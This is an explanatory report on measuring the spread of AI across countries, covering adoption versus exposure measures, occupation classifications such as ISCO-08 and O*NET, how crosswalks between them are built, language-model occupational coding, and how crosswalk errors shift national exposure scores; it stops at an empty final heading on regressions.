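# Internationally Comparable Statistics on the Spread of AI

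## What is being measured, and how countries classify work

AI diffusion is the spread of AI use through a country's people, firms and tasks over time. Governments track it to learn which workers and industries AI is reaching, how quickly, and how it affects jobs, pay and output. Statistical offices, central banks, university researchers and AI companies publish figures on it, and the differences between countries look very large. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of people who use AI at above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

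No plausible measurement error would close a gap of that size. But most of the comparisons governments want are finer, such as one rich country with its neighbour, this year with last year, or clerks with technicians. In these comparisons, differences in survey questions or job codes can easily affect the figures as much as real differences do. To judge them, a reader needs to know what each figure measures and how statistical offices classify work into occupations, because researchers organise most of what they know about AI and jobs by occupation.

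### Four quantities under one name

In headlines, "AI adoption" can mean any of four things. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The AI adoption rate is the share of a defined population (firms, workers or residents) that reports or shows AI use in a stated period. Intensity is how much those users use AI, measured in hours, days or tasks. Economic effect is the change in output, employment or pay caused by that use.

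Exposure, adoption, intensity and economic effect are separate quantities, and knowing one does not give the others. In a call centre, exposure is the share of an agent's tasks that a chatbot could speed up, adoption is the share of agents who use one, and intensity is the number of calls in which they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the economic effect in a large call centre that deployed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Agents there resolved 15% more issues an hour, as cited in *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Murugan and colleagues compute exposure for 141 countries and say explicitly that their measure does not forecast adoption, wages or job losses.

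Even measures of AI adoption can be confused with one another. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three figures from late 2025: about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of the US workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the workforce had jobs in firms that had adopted AI. Each figure is sound, but they measure different things.

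The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. Each firm counts equally, regardless of size. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals, and covers only generative AI. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior executives and weights their answers by the number of people each firm employs. It therefore counts everyone who works at a firm that has adopted AI, including people who have never used it. In the same survey, the figure is 54% when the question covers only large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

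Adoption rates can differ widely depending only on whether they count firms, workers who use AI, or workers whose employer uses it. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine employ 10 people each and use no AI. The tenth employs 110 and has bought an AI system, which 40 of its staff use. AI has then been adopted by 10% of firms and is used by 20% of workers, while 55% of workers are employed by a firm that has it. US employment is similarly concentrated. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of firms and hold 56% of employment, and the largest firms also have the highest adoption rates. Published figures also differ because of how survey questions are worded and who answers them.

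None of these rates measures how much people use AI. In the survey behind the 41%, about 35% of the workforce had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. In the Atlanta Fed survey, 35% of executives used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29% used it for between one and five hours. A person who asks a chatbot for a synonym and a programmer who works with one all day count equally in the adoption rate, so two countries could each report 41% even if one had several times as many hours of use as the other.

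Surveys of this kind measure AI's economic effect mostly by asking for opinions, which vary with the respondent. Allen cites research by Yotzov and colleagues in which senior leaders expected larger productivity gains from AI, and lower employment, than workers did.

### How a job becomes a code

Occupation statistics usually start with a person describing a job. A labour force survey or census asks for the job title and main tasks, and a clerk or program then looks up the answer in an index. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes such an index for the country's Standard Occupational Classification (UK SOC). It lists job titles alphabetically with the code of each title's group, and includes notes on finding the right entry from the descriptions people typically give. Statisticians receive the code, while the person's own words stay in the microdata, the individual records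 behind the published totals, if the office keeps them at all.

The international reference for these codes is ISCO-08, the occupation classification of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. ISCO-08 therefore classifies jobs. A person belongs to an occupation only through a main, second or former job, and a statistician has to state which.

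ISCO-08 is a tree with four levels, and each digit of a code is one step down. For a family doctor the steps are these:

| Level | Groups at this level | Code | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 10 | 2 | Professionals |
| Sub-major group | 43 | 22 | Health professionals |
| Minor group | 130 | 221 | Medical doctors |
| Unit group | 436 | 2211 | Generalist medical practitioners |

ISCO-08 classifies jobs by the skill level their tasks require and by field of specialisation. Skill level largely determines the major group, the broadest category. The table in ANC's *Definitions of major groups, sub-major groups, minor groups and unit groups* lists elementary occupations at level 1, clerical, service, farming, craft and machine work at level 2, technicians at level 3, professionals at level 4, and managers at levels 3 and 4. Nursing and midwifery professionals (222) and nursing and midwifery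 associate professionals (322) are in different major groups, so two countries with nearly identical hospitals can report different numbers of professionals if their statisticians assign nurses' work different skill levels.

Assigning occupation codes also gets harder with each digit. The answer "doctor" determines the first three digits but not the fourth, because specialists have their own code (2212). "Programmer" could mean a software developer (2512) or an applications programmer (2514). The number of digits used in a published figure therefore affects both how reliable and how informative it is.

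### National systems and their links to ISCO

The ILO's resolution on ISCO-08 asks each country to "endeavour to compile data that can be converted" to the system and to tell the ILO how its national groups relate to it. The ILO does not require countries to use ISCO-08 itself, and many governments keep their own classification and convert their data.

They do so partly because the world list fits no single country well. ISCO-08 has unit groups for traditional chiefs and heads of village and for water and firewood collectors, the latter of which the European Commission names as a group with no economic activity in the EU. Domestic users also want local job titles and more detail. In the UK, users of the four-digit system complained that its 412 groups were too coarse, and the Government Analysis Function's *Extended Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) 2020* now divides the same jobs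 into 1,384 six-digit groups. The Australian Bureau of Statistics works with government, industry and training bodies on a national classification that reflects "the structure and language of the modern Australian workforce", according to its *Consultation draft* for the 2027 version.

National systems vary in how closely they follow ISCO. The UK SOC follows it fairly closely. The UK government's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document SOC FINAL* describes the UK SOC's broad categories as aligned with ISCO as far as possible, and the UK SOC's coding index links job titles directly to ISCO-08 codes. The US SOC is a separate system, despite the shared name, and its 2018 version has 867 detailed occupations.

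O*NET, the US government database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of US occupations, builds on the US SOC. It splits some SOC occupations further, for a total of 1,016, and holds data on 923 of them. O*NET is distinctive for its list of tasks. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance; the rest are "supplemental". Workers in the occupations and occupational experts supply the data in rounds. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, the August 2026 release added new data from these sources for 208 of 912 occupations, so about 700 others kept answers from earlier years.

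The European Commission's counterpart to O*NET is ESCO, a list of occupations and skills in 28 languages. According to the Commission's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* page, every ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one ISCO-08 unit group and is never broader than that group. Assigning ESCO's 3,039 occupations to ISCO's 436 unit groups therefore takes no judgement. Each ESCO profile lists the knowledge, skills and competences that experts thought relevant to the occupation, according to the Commission's *Occupations* page, whereas O*NET lists what people in the occupation do.

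All these systems change, but at different times. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedule, US agencies will switch to a new SOC from 2028. Australia will replace its 2024 version with the 2027 one. ONS is revising the UK SOC, adding groups where the number of job titles has grown enough to justify them and merging others. A table linking the US, UK and Australian codes used in 2026 will need rebuilding by the end of the decade.

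### Why the tasks are American and the job counts are not

Most exposure scores start from tasks, a method that Eloundou and colleagues popularised for recent AI in 2024. As Murugan and colleagues describe it, a researcher lists the tasks in an occupation and asks whether AI would halve the time each one takes without loss of quality. Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and a language model, GPT-4, answer this question. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, so an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, 8 of which pass the test, scores 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

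Such a score reflects AI capabilities at a particular time, because the raters worked from a description of what models could then do (summarise a medium-length document, for example) and could not do (repair equipment). It also treats tasks as separable. Two occupations with the same average score can fare quite differently where tasks form a chain, or where one task that AI cannot do holds up the others. Murugan and colleagues take this objection from Demirer and colleagues and from Gans and Goldfarb.

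The method needs a task list for every occupation, which is expensive to produce. Someone has to write the task statements, find workers in hundreds of occupations to rate them, and repeat the work every few years. The US government has published O\*NET since 1998 and lets anyone download it, and researchers elsewhere have mostly borrowed it. Day, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) matched the 412 UK groups to the 1,016 American occupations in *Mapping UK SOC2020 to O\*NET* to use US skills data for British jobs.

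The alternatives only partly avoid this problem. The UK has built its own task library for its six-digit occupations, according to the government's *Summary of methodology* (2026). Kernohan's *The UK Standard Skills Classification gets an update* puts its size at 22,583 tasks. The *Appendix B full methodology* lists the O*NET tasks as one of four inputs, alongside British sources such as the National Careers Service. ILO researchers started from Polish data with 29,753 tasks. They had 1,640 workers judge a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the judgements, and trained a model on the result to score the rest. The scores conveniently use ISCO-08 codes, but the tasks describe Polish jobs.

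Employment counts are far better, because every country that runs a census or labour force survey has to classify its workers anyway. The ILO gathers the national results and publishes them in ISCO-08. Murugan and colleagues could use two-digit counts for 141 countries, but these data were missing for China, Canada and Saudi Arabia.

Researchers estimate how exposed a country's workforce is to AI by multiplying each occupation's exposure score by its job count. If the scores use US codes and the job counts use ISCO codes, they need a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes in one classification to those in another. The European Commission publishes an official crosswalk between ESCO and O*NET, and researchers have made many others using expert judgement, software or both. Scores already in ISCO-08 don't need a crosswalk, but they still have to be averaged because they cover 436 groups,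 while the international job counts cover about 40.

### When two figures are comparable

Two statistics from different countries are comparable when they match on five conditions.

1. Concept. Both figures have to measure the same one of the four quantities, with the same definition of AI. The American 18% and 41% fail here before anyone asks about units, since the first covers AI in general and the second only generative AI.

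2. Population. The figures have to describe the same kind of unit, with the same groups left out and the same weighting. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so a survey that skipped the smallest businesses would miss most American firms while still covering most American workers.

3. Reference period. This means both the date of the survey and the stretch of time the question covers. Among US workers, 41% reported any use of generative AI at work in November 2025 and 35% reported use in the previous week. A year earlier the first figure was 31%, so comparing one country's autumn with another's previous autumn could create a gap of ten points out of nothing.

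4. Classification. Occupations and industries have to follow the same system at the same digit level, or pass through a crosswalk whose errors someone has measured. Industry codes cause trouble as well. US statistics place pharmaceutical companies in manufacturing and life-science research firms in professional services, and Allen suggests this may partly explain why health care seems to lag in AI use.

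5. Stability over time. The question, the definition and the classification have to stay fixed, or the series has a break: a jump that comes from the change in method. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Reported adoption jumped by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, a rise of 159%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, a rise of 47%. An office can measure a break of this kind by putting the old and new questions to separate halves of its sample for a few rounds. Without such an overlap, nobody can say how much of the jump came from the new wording and how much from firms that had just started using AI.

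## How occupation crosswalks are built

Using a crosswalk takes some thought because codes can split or merge between classifications. When US agencies moved from the 2010 to the 2018 version of the US SOC, the group for public relations and fundraising managers split into two, and the groups for librarians and audio-visual collections specialists merged into one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) lists both changes in its table linking the two versions.

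Exposure scores and headcounts need different treatment when occupation groups split or merge. If a group splits, a researcher can copy its score to both new groups, assuming they do similar work, but has to divide its headcount between them. If two groups merge, the researcher adds the headcounts and averages the scores. The shares used for dividing and averaging are the crosswalk weights. Employment in each group is the natural basis for these weights, but researchers often lack employment data at the level of detail they need and weight every code equally. For example, the Eworx software package that converts data between ISCO and the US SOC sums counts and takes the unweighted mean of scores.

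Statisticians and researchers build a crosswalk by having experts read and match the occupation definitions, by chaining existing crosswalks together, or by having software compare the texts and people check the results.

### Tables drawn up by experts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012) describes how staff built the official table that links ISCO-08 to the 2010 US SOC. They started with an older table between ISCO-88, the predecessor of ISCO-08, and the 2000 SOC, and replaced the codes on both sides with their successors. They then read the definition and example titles of every detailed ISCO-08 group to confirm the match, and put an asterisk beside each ISCO code that corresponded to more than one US code. Next, they reversed the table to find US occupations with no match. Managers reviewed the draft, staff checked it again for inconsistencies, and the committee responsible for the SOC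 approved it in July 2012.

The staff deliberately left out some real overlaps because including every incidental match would have made the table harder to use. For example, US property and real estate managers share tasks with two ISCO groups of service managers, but the table links them only to ISCO's real estate agents and property managers. ISCO-08 has separate groups for supervisors in only six areas, and the US SOC has many more. Where ISCO had no counterpart, the staff matched supervisors to the most skilled workers they supervise. First-line supervisors in food preparation are therefore matched to chefs and cooks, not kitchen helpers, so a score for ISCO's cooks computed from US data will include some supervisory work.

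A few US occupations have no good match in ISCO. Two US codes match only a three-digit ISCO group, and the Bureau lists twelve more as weak matches, usually noting that ISCO has no other category for them. It pairs fundraisers with debt collectors, motion picture projectionists with a residual group of elementary workers, and computer and information research scientists with systems analysts. The last pairing matters for work on AI because few occupations are closer to AI.

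The list of weak matches is a strength of the expert method because users can see which judgements are doubtful and test what happens without them. But experts rarely redo the matching. The Bureau of Labor Statistics built this crosswalk for the 2010 SOC, so anyone with data in 2018 SOC codes must first convert them to 2010 codes.

### Chained joins

Such translation through several tables in a row is a chained join. A much-reused version comes from Warsaw, in the Institute for Structural Research's *Occupation classifications crosswalks*, which Hardy (2016) put online together with the code. It carries O\*NET data over to ISCO in a fixed sequence:

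1. Trim the O\*NET codes. An O\*NET code is a six-digit US SOC code with a two-digit suffix, so removing the suffix gives the SOC code.
2. Average the O\*NET values over all occupations that now share a SOC code.
3. Attach the ISCO codes. For ISCO-08 the Institute takes the pairs from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and for ISCO-88 from the US National Crosswalk Service Center.
4. Average again, over all the SOC codes that share an ISCO group.
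5. If the employment data have only three, two or one digits, average once more.

No expert makes a new judgement about any occupation in this process. The accuracy of the result depends on the tables being joined and on how the codes happen to be grouped, because the process takes averages of averages. Suppose two SOC codes belong to one ISCO group. The first SOC code contains two O\*NET occupations with exposure scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the second contains a single occupation with a score of 0.2. Step 2 gives 0.6 and 0.2, and step 4 gives 0.4. If 90 people work in the occupation scored 0.9, 10 in the one scored 0.3 and 100 in the one scored 0.2, the average score across workers is 0.52. The next section covers how much such differences change national results.

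*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) counts 1,131 pairs in the Warsaw file for ISCO-08, linking 839 US codes to all 436 ISCO groups. Of the US codes, 683 (about four in five) have a single ISCO partner, 102 have two, 30 have three and 24 have between four and 17. Each ISCO group, however, is paired with an average of 2.6 US codes, so nearly every score in ISCO-08 codes is likely to involve some averaging.

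Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the Warsaw file to map all 18,796 task statements of a 2026 O\*NET release to ISCO-08, and they document each adjustment they made. Because the file uses 2010 codes, they first converted current O\*NET codes back to 2010 ones. For 97 codes with several 2010 predecessors, they divided the weight equally. Four computing occupations (penetration testers, information security engineers, digital forensics analysts and blockchain engineers) had no predecessor, and they assigned these by hand to "computer occupations, all other". For two codes missing from the Warsaw file, they used the ISCO match of a neighbouring code, which put surgical technologists into a residual group of health associate professionals. Seven ISCO groups received no tasks and were given those of their three-digit parent groups. The three military groups dropped out.

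They also used different weights from the Warsaw script. A US code with *k* partners in ISCO gives each partner 1/*k* of its weight, so a code with four partners counts a quarter as much in each as a code with one. This stops a vaguely defined occupation from dominating many groups, but it assumes that the occupation's workers are spread evenly across those groups. The result covers 433 groups, which have between 5 and 860 tasks each, with a median of 48. Only 403 of the task sets are distinct, because some groups draw on exactly the same US occupations, and no AI rating of the tasks can distinguish those groups.

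### Text matching checked by people

To link ESCO and O\*NET, the European Commission and the US Department of Labor compared the occupation descriptions directly. Between mid-2021 and mid-2022, they worked through the O\*NET occupations in three batches, each a random sample stratified by SOC group.

A language model first converts the title and description of every occupation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The Commission's team had fine-tuned this model, a version of BERT, on expert feedback, national classifications, qualifications and job advertisements. The ten ESCO occupations with the most similar numbers become the candidate matches for each O\*NET occupation. A validator reads both descriptions and labels the relation between them according to written rules. Another validator checks the label, and if the two disagree, a third validator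 joins the review. The US team uses its knowledge of O\*NET to review the results, and the two teams discuss any remaining disagreements. Meanwhile, the data scientists use the labels from the finished batch to choose a better model for the next one.

The labels are as important as the pairs because each has a different consequence for moving an exposure score from an occupation on one list to its match on the other. The Commission calls a match exact when the two occupations have the same scope. The other labels follow the usual convention for linking vocabularies.

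| Label | Relation between A and B | A's score, applied to B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both cover the same jobs | Fits |
| Broad | B is wider than A | Describes only part of B |
| Narrow | B is only a part of A | Averages over jobs that B does not include |
| Close | Very similar, with somewhat different boundaries | Fits approximately |
| Related | Some connection, such as shared tasks, but too loose for the other labels | May not fit at all |

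Broad and narrow matches swap labels when the table is read from ESCO to O\*NET rather than from O\*NET to ESCO. The Commission publishes two versions of the crosswalk, one with the exact, broad, narrow and close matches and one that also includes related matches. The related matches did not go through the quality check or the American review, so the Commission rates them as lower-quality data. They are best left out of work on exposure.

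The two accuracy figures cited for this crosswalk, 85% and 90%, measure how often the best of the three models the team tried ranked a validated match first, before anyone corrected its output. Of the pairs that validators labelled exact, the model had ranked 85% first among its suggestions. The figure rises to 90% when narrow, broad and close matches are included. These figures don't measure the share of O\*NET occupations that have an exact match in ESCO, or the error rate of the finished table, which should be lower than the model's because people checked it. They may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because validators judged pairs that a model had proposed. In the procedure as described, a good match outside the ten suggestions would never have counted as a miss.

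Day and colleagues also combined software with human judgement when they matched the UK SOC to O\*NET, but their software compared job titles instead of descriptions. They first matched occupations by name. Then a program called CASCOT compared about 30,000 British job titles with about 55,000 American ones and produced candidate matches for each UK group, and an expert coder chose among them. This gave nothing suitable for 64 of the 412 UK groups, so they ran the match in reverse, from O\*NET to the UK list. Another 22 groups matched only O\*NET occupations without data, so the expert looked for the next closest occupation that had data, or fell back on the matches of the wider three-digit group.

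In the finished table, 168 UK groups (41%) have a single O\*NET partner and another 102 have two. The mean is 2.81 and the maximum is 38. To get one value per UK group, researchers have to combine the values of its partners. An earlier feasibility study, *Developing occupational skills profiles for the UK*, planned to weight them by the quality of each match. The ONS averages the values of the matched O\*NET occupations when it assigns skill levels to survey respondents. In its 2022 *Taxonomy Evaluation Document*, the UK government's Taxonomy Oversight Group warned that, in the earlier match to the 2010 UK SOC, some occupations lacked a partner or relied heavily on averaging. The group still endorsed O\*NET because it judged that building a British system of similar depth from scratch would be unfeasible.

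An occupation's only match in a crosswalk can still be a poor one. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' table, the only match for fundraisers is debt collectors. Sweden's public employment service therefore records the type of each match when it links its occupations to ESCO. According to JobTech Development's *Mapping ESCO Skills and Occupations* (2024), only 22% of the occupations had an exact match in 2024, and most matches were broad. This is low given that Sweden's classification builds on ISCO-08 and its analysts do the matching largely by hand. Petter Nygård, who presented the work, attributed the low share to differences in how finely the two lists divide occupations, in the qualifications they require and in which industries are common in Sweden. He thought closer review would raise the share but take considerable effort.

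### From O\*NET to Australia

Researchers can combine these methods when a country has good official tables but none to O\*NET, as in Australia. In December 2024 the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA) replaced ANZSCO, an older list shared with New Zealand. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Data downloads* (2024) offers tables from OSCA to ANZSCO, ISCO-08 and New Zealand's new list. To get O\*NET data for jobs coded in ANZSCO, a researcher can therefore use the ESCO crosswalk to go from O\*NET to ISCO-08, then use the Australian tables to go from ISCO-08 to OSCA and from OSCA to ANZSCO. Giles did this in a 2026 blog post, *The boring part first*, and published the code.

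The first join loses detail. The ESCO crosswalk covers individual ESCO occupations, but the Australian table links to ISCO-08 at the four-digit level, so Giles had to combine the ESCO occupations into their four-digit ISCO groups. A few rows of the crosswalk had only a three-digit ISCO code and dropped out. Codes split, merged or disappeared at every later step.

| Event | Example | What the analyst has to decide |
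|---|---|---|
| Split | O\*NET's legislators have several ISCO partners, and so do OSCA's engineering technologists | Whether each partner gets the full score, and how to divide headcounts |
| Merge | Two O\*NET occupations share ISCO's group for managers of sports, recreation and cultural centres | Whether both count equally or by employment |
| Drop | The Australian tables fill the code field with x's where no counterpart exists | Whether to leave a gap, borrow from a neighbour or use the wider group |

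Chains also create unintended links. The US table puts motion picture projectionists into ISCO's residual group of elementary workers. A chain that used this table would assign data on projectionists to every Australian occupation in that group, whatever its workers do, because it links any two occupations that share an ISCO group. To limit such links, Giles kept a US occupation attached to a four-digit ANZSCO group only if at least half of the group's detailed occupations supported the link. The 50% threshold is a judgment call. A stricter rule removes more false links, but also true ones that apply to only part of the group.

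Most O\*NET occupations remained after these steps. Giles was more worried about occupations that had ended up in the wrong group, and about losses concentrated in certain fields. He concluded that comparing descriptions directly, as the Commission did, would be easier to justify. The post took an afternoon, used code written largely by an AI model, and is useful mainly as a list of things that go wrong. Official tables also change. The Australian Bureau of Statistics corrected minor errors in its tables in July 2025, according to its *OSCA* page, so analysts need to record which version they used.

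### The same job title, different codes

Every method so far starts from codes and assumes that a given ISCO code covers the same jobs in every country. Statistical offices assign the codes using national indexes of job titles. Tijdens and Kaandorp (2018), in *Validating occupational coding indexes for use in multicountry surveys*, checked whether these indexes agree. They merged 20 national indexes, translated the titles into English with online dictionaries and Google Translate, and set aside records they could not translate or whose code does not exist in ISCO-08. The remaining 60,559 records contained 5,350 titles that occurred more than once.

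Only 64% of these titles had the same four-digit ISCO-08 code throughout. The share was 70% at three digits, 74% at two digits and 80% at one digit, where there are only ten groups and all professionals fall into one. Using coarser data therefore helps less than one might expect, and no crosswalk can repair the problem, because the errors are in the codes before the crosswalk is applied.

The 64% is a share of job titles, not workers, so a rare title counts as much as "nurse". Part of the disagreement must also come from translation, where words such as "chief", "supervisor" and "manager" caused particular trouble. Tijdens (2023), in *Do national coding indexes code the same occupations similarly?*, repeated the exercise with 25 indexes and better translation software. This version compared each title with a reference database of occupations, and 71.6% of the titles processed by then had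 the same code as in the database. Because the work was unfinished and the method of comparison had changed, the two figures don't show that agreement improved between 2018 and 2023.

Some of the causes are simply invented or outdated codes. The indexes in the 2023 study contained about 1,300 different four-digit codes, although ISCO-08 has only 436. Azerbaijan and Bulgaria code historians as 2633, the correct ISCO-08 code. Romania's index has 2443, the code for historians in ISCO-88, and Spain's has 2822, which does not exist in ISCO-08. Invented or outdated codes affected about 10% of records. An office could find them in an afternoon by comparing its index with the official list.

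Disagreement is also large within a single country. In *Measurement error in occupational coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used the CASCOT software to recode Dutch respondents' written answers to a European survey. At the one-digit level, the new code differed from the original for 33.7% of last jobs and 40% of current jobs. Either set of codes could be wrong, so these are rates of disagreement, not error.

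### Coding with language models

A large language model can read a job description in almost any wording, so it could in principle code answers from all countries by the same rules. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test, in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system searches the ISCO-88 index for the thirty entries most similar to a job description, and a language model narrows these to five and then picks a code. They tested it on 36,062 job descriptions that human coders had already coded, taken from a study of lymphoma in East Asia.

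| Digits of ISCO-88 | Language model with index | Older coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.7% | 43.8–58.1% |
| Two | 64.7% | 37.2–51.4% |
| Three | 55.8% | 22.9–33.3% |
| Four | 42.6% | 17.7–26.0% |

The figures give the share of descriptions that received the same code as in the original study. The four-digit figure of 42.6% is less poor than it sounds, because two coding centres agreed on only 51–56% when they coded the same descriptions for the lymphoma study. The original coders used a national classification, working from answers in Chinese, and the study's team later converted the codes to ISCO-88, so some of the model's apparent errors may come from the conversion. Langezaal and colleagues used a small, compressed model because job records are often confidential and have to stay on local computers. A larger model would probably do better.

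The errors were far from random. Accuracy was 69.8% for professionals, 38.0% for clerks, 27.8% for technicians and associate professionals, and 13.6% for managers. ISCO-88 separates chief executives from managers of small firms by company size, which people seldom mention. Bookkeepers, whom ISCO-88 counts as associate professionals, got the right code in 2.3% of cases, and more than half were coded as accounting clerks. A country that coded its survey this way would report more clerks and fewer technicians than one that used the original coders. This is a problem for research on AI because many exposure scores are highest for clerical work.

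In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025), a language model that assigned O\*NET codes to job titles from online profiles sometimes produced codes that don't exist. The researchers looked these up in tables of older SOC versions and replaced any they couldn't find with the code whose title shared the most words. This ensures that every code is valid, but some may still be wrong. The UK government used GPT-5.4 to score how important each skill is to each six-digit occupation, and *Appendix B* (2026) reports that the same prompt on the same data gave significantly different scores from one run to the next. The scores varied much less when the model was asked separately how likely a job in the group is to need the skill and how important the skill is if it does.

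For a statistical office, the larger obstacle may be that language models don't give reliable confidence scores. Many older tools attach a probability to each code, so an office can accept the high-probability codes automatically and send the rest to people. Langezaal and colleagues estimate that this reduces the manual work by 20–56% when the threshold is 95%. They suggest calibrating a language model's scores against a small sample coded by experts, but they have not yet tested this.

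## How crosswalk errors change the results

A national exposure score is the average AI exposure of a country's workers. To compute it, a researcher multiplies the number of people in each occupation, *c*, by the occupation's exposure score, *e*, adds up the products and divides by total employment:

*n* = Σ(*c* × *e*) / Σ*c*

A crosswalk can affect either number. If the scores are for US occupations and the job counts are for ISCO groups, the crosswalk determines *e*. If a statistical office counts jobs using a national classification and converts the counts to ISCO, a crosswalk also determines *c*.

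With this formula, Murugan and colleagues get scores from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The scores of all 141 countries lie within a range of 0.23, so an error of a few hundredths is large by comparison.

### One group, three possible scores

In a hypothetical example, one ISCO group corresponds to two US occupations, with scores of 0.60 and 0.20. The group needs a single score, which depends on how the two occupations are weighted. The group holds 10% of a country's employment, and 30% of its workers do the higher-scoring job.

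| Weights | Share given to the occupation scored 0.60 | Group score | Error in the national score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| US employment | 90% | 0.56 | 0.024 |
| True mix in the country | 30% | 0.32 | none |

Here equal weights, which use no data at all, do better than real data from the wrong country.

The error is the product of three numbers: the group's share of employment, the gap between the assumed and the true share of workers in the higher-scoring occupation, and the gap between the two scores. For the US weights, the error is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.024. The choice of weights hardly matters if any of the three numbers is close to zero, for example when two US occupations in the same ISCO group have nearly the same score.

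An error of 0.024 is about a tenth of the range between Burundi and Luxembourg, and an error of 0.008 is about 3%. But countries in the middle are closely spaced. In Murugan and colleagues' figures, Tajikistan is at the 21st percentile with 0.222 and Russia is at the 75th with 0.298, so more than half of the countries fall within a span of 0.076, about one for every 0.001. If they are evenly spread, an error of 0.008 would move a country by about eight places and an error of 0.024 by about 24.

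This is the effect of a single group. International job counts use about 40 groups, and their errors can cancel out. The errors add up if the borrowed weights are biased in the same direction in many groups, for example because the US employs more people than other countries do in the computer-based version of each job.

### Where the errors come from

**Many-to-many links.** In the example, both US occupations belonged to the ISCO group, but many links are looser. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ISCO group consists almost entirely of one US occupation with a score of 0.30, but the crosswalk also links it to an occupation with a score of 0.90 that has three other ISCO partners. Equal weights give the group a score of 0.60. Under the 1/*k* rule that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use, the second occupation counts a quarter as much as the first, so the weights become 80% and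 20% and the score falls to 0.42. The correct score is close to 0.30, so the rule removes more than half of the error without employment data. The rule does worse when most of the loosely linked occupation's workers belong to the group.

The ILO's database has no employment counts for four-digit occupations in any country. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore weighted the occupations within each broader group using US data for high-income countries and Colombia's household survey for all others. The Colombian weights are only a proxy for low-income countries, most of which are in Africa.

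Better ISCO data would not fully solve the problem. In the worked example, both US occupations have the same four-digit ISCO code, so even a survey that coded every respondent correctly at four digits could not show the 30/70 split. A statistical office would need the respondents' own job descriptions or a national classification that divides the group further.

**Codes that drop out.** If a join loses some workers, the average score changes by the share lost times the average score of the remaining workers minus that of the lost workers. Murugan and colleagues left out the armed forces, which have no exposure score. Among countries that report any soldiers, their median share of employment is 0.42%, so the omission hardly matters in most countries. In Iraq the share is 5.11%. If Iraqi soldiers' true score were 0.20 below that of other workers, leaving them out would raise the national score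 by 0.010.

Losses can be much larger, even between two classifications from the same country. In *It's a Match, Isn't It?*, Kößler, Johnson and colleagues (2026) attached O\*NET data on job control, meaning how much say people have over their work, to workers in a US health and attitudes survey. The survey uses the Census Bureau's occupation codes, which are coarser than O\*NET's. Of 993 O\*NET codes, 445 (45%) matched no Census code. More than 99% of the survey's 9,246 workers (all but 45) had an occupation code that appeared in the merged data, but 35% had no job control score, because O\*NET had no data or the codes did not match. Reporting only the share of matched workers would hide these missing scores.

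About 39% of the workers left without a score had a college degree, compared with 31% of those with one. Non-Hispanic white men were more likely than other groups to have a score. The pattern is specific to job control, but a similar loss of graduates would probably make a country look less exposed to AI than it is, because exposure scores are highest in office work.

Averaging detailed scores up to the two-digit level of the job counts doesn't change the national score if researchers weight them by the country's own employment, because the formula applies the same weights. Researchers who lack those weights have to guess them. The script from the Institute for Structural Research takes a simple mean, so an occupation with 2,000 workers counts as much as one with 200,000. Murugan and colleagues also use simple means, and note that sub-major group 26 puts lawyers together with musicians.

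One-digit occupation codes lose a great deal of detail. When Espinal Maya used them in earlier work to link US and Colombian occupations, 440 Colombian occupations shared nine sets of tasks, and surgeons could not be distinguished from statisticians. The later index still has to use one-digit job counts for 20 of its 146 countries, so their scores are less reliable than those of the 126 countries with two-digit counts.

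Merging even a few occupations into one code can hide large differences between them. Kößler and colleagues examined Census codes that combine several O\*NET occupations. On a scale from 0 to 100, job control differed by an average of 8.5 points between the highest and lowest occupation in the same code. Embalmers and funeral attendants, which share a code, differed by 27 points. The average gap was about 80% of the standard deviation across all O\*NET occupations, which was 10.5 points.

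**Errors along a chain.** Suppose each join in a chain adds random error with a variance equal to 10% of the variance of the true scores. After three joins, the true scores account for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the variance in the measured scores. This share is the reliability of the scores. The 77% figure assumes that the errors at each join are independent, which is optimistic because new occupations and residual "all other" groups cause errors in every table. If each join repeated the same error, the error variance would be nine times that of one join instead of three times, and reliability would fall to 53%. The reliability of a real chain probably lies between these two figures.

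### What the errors do to a regression

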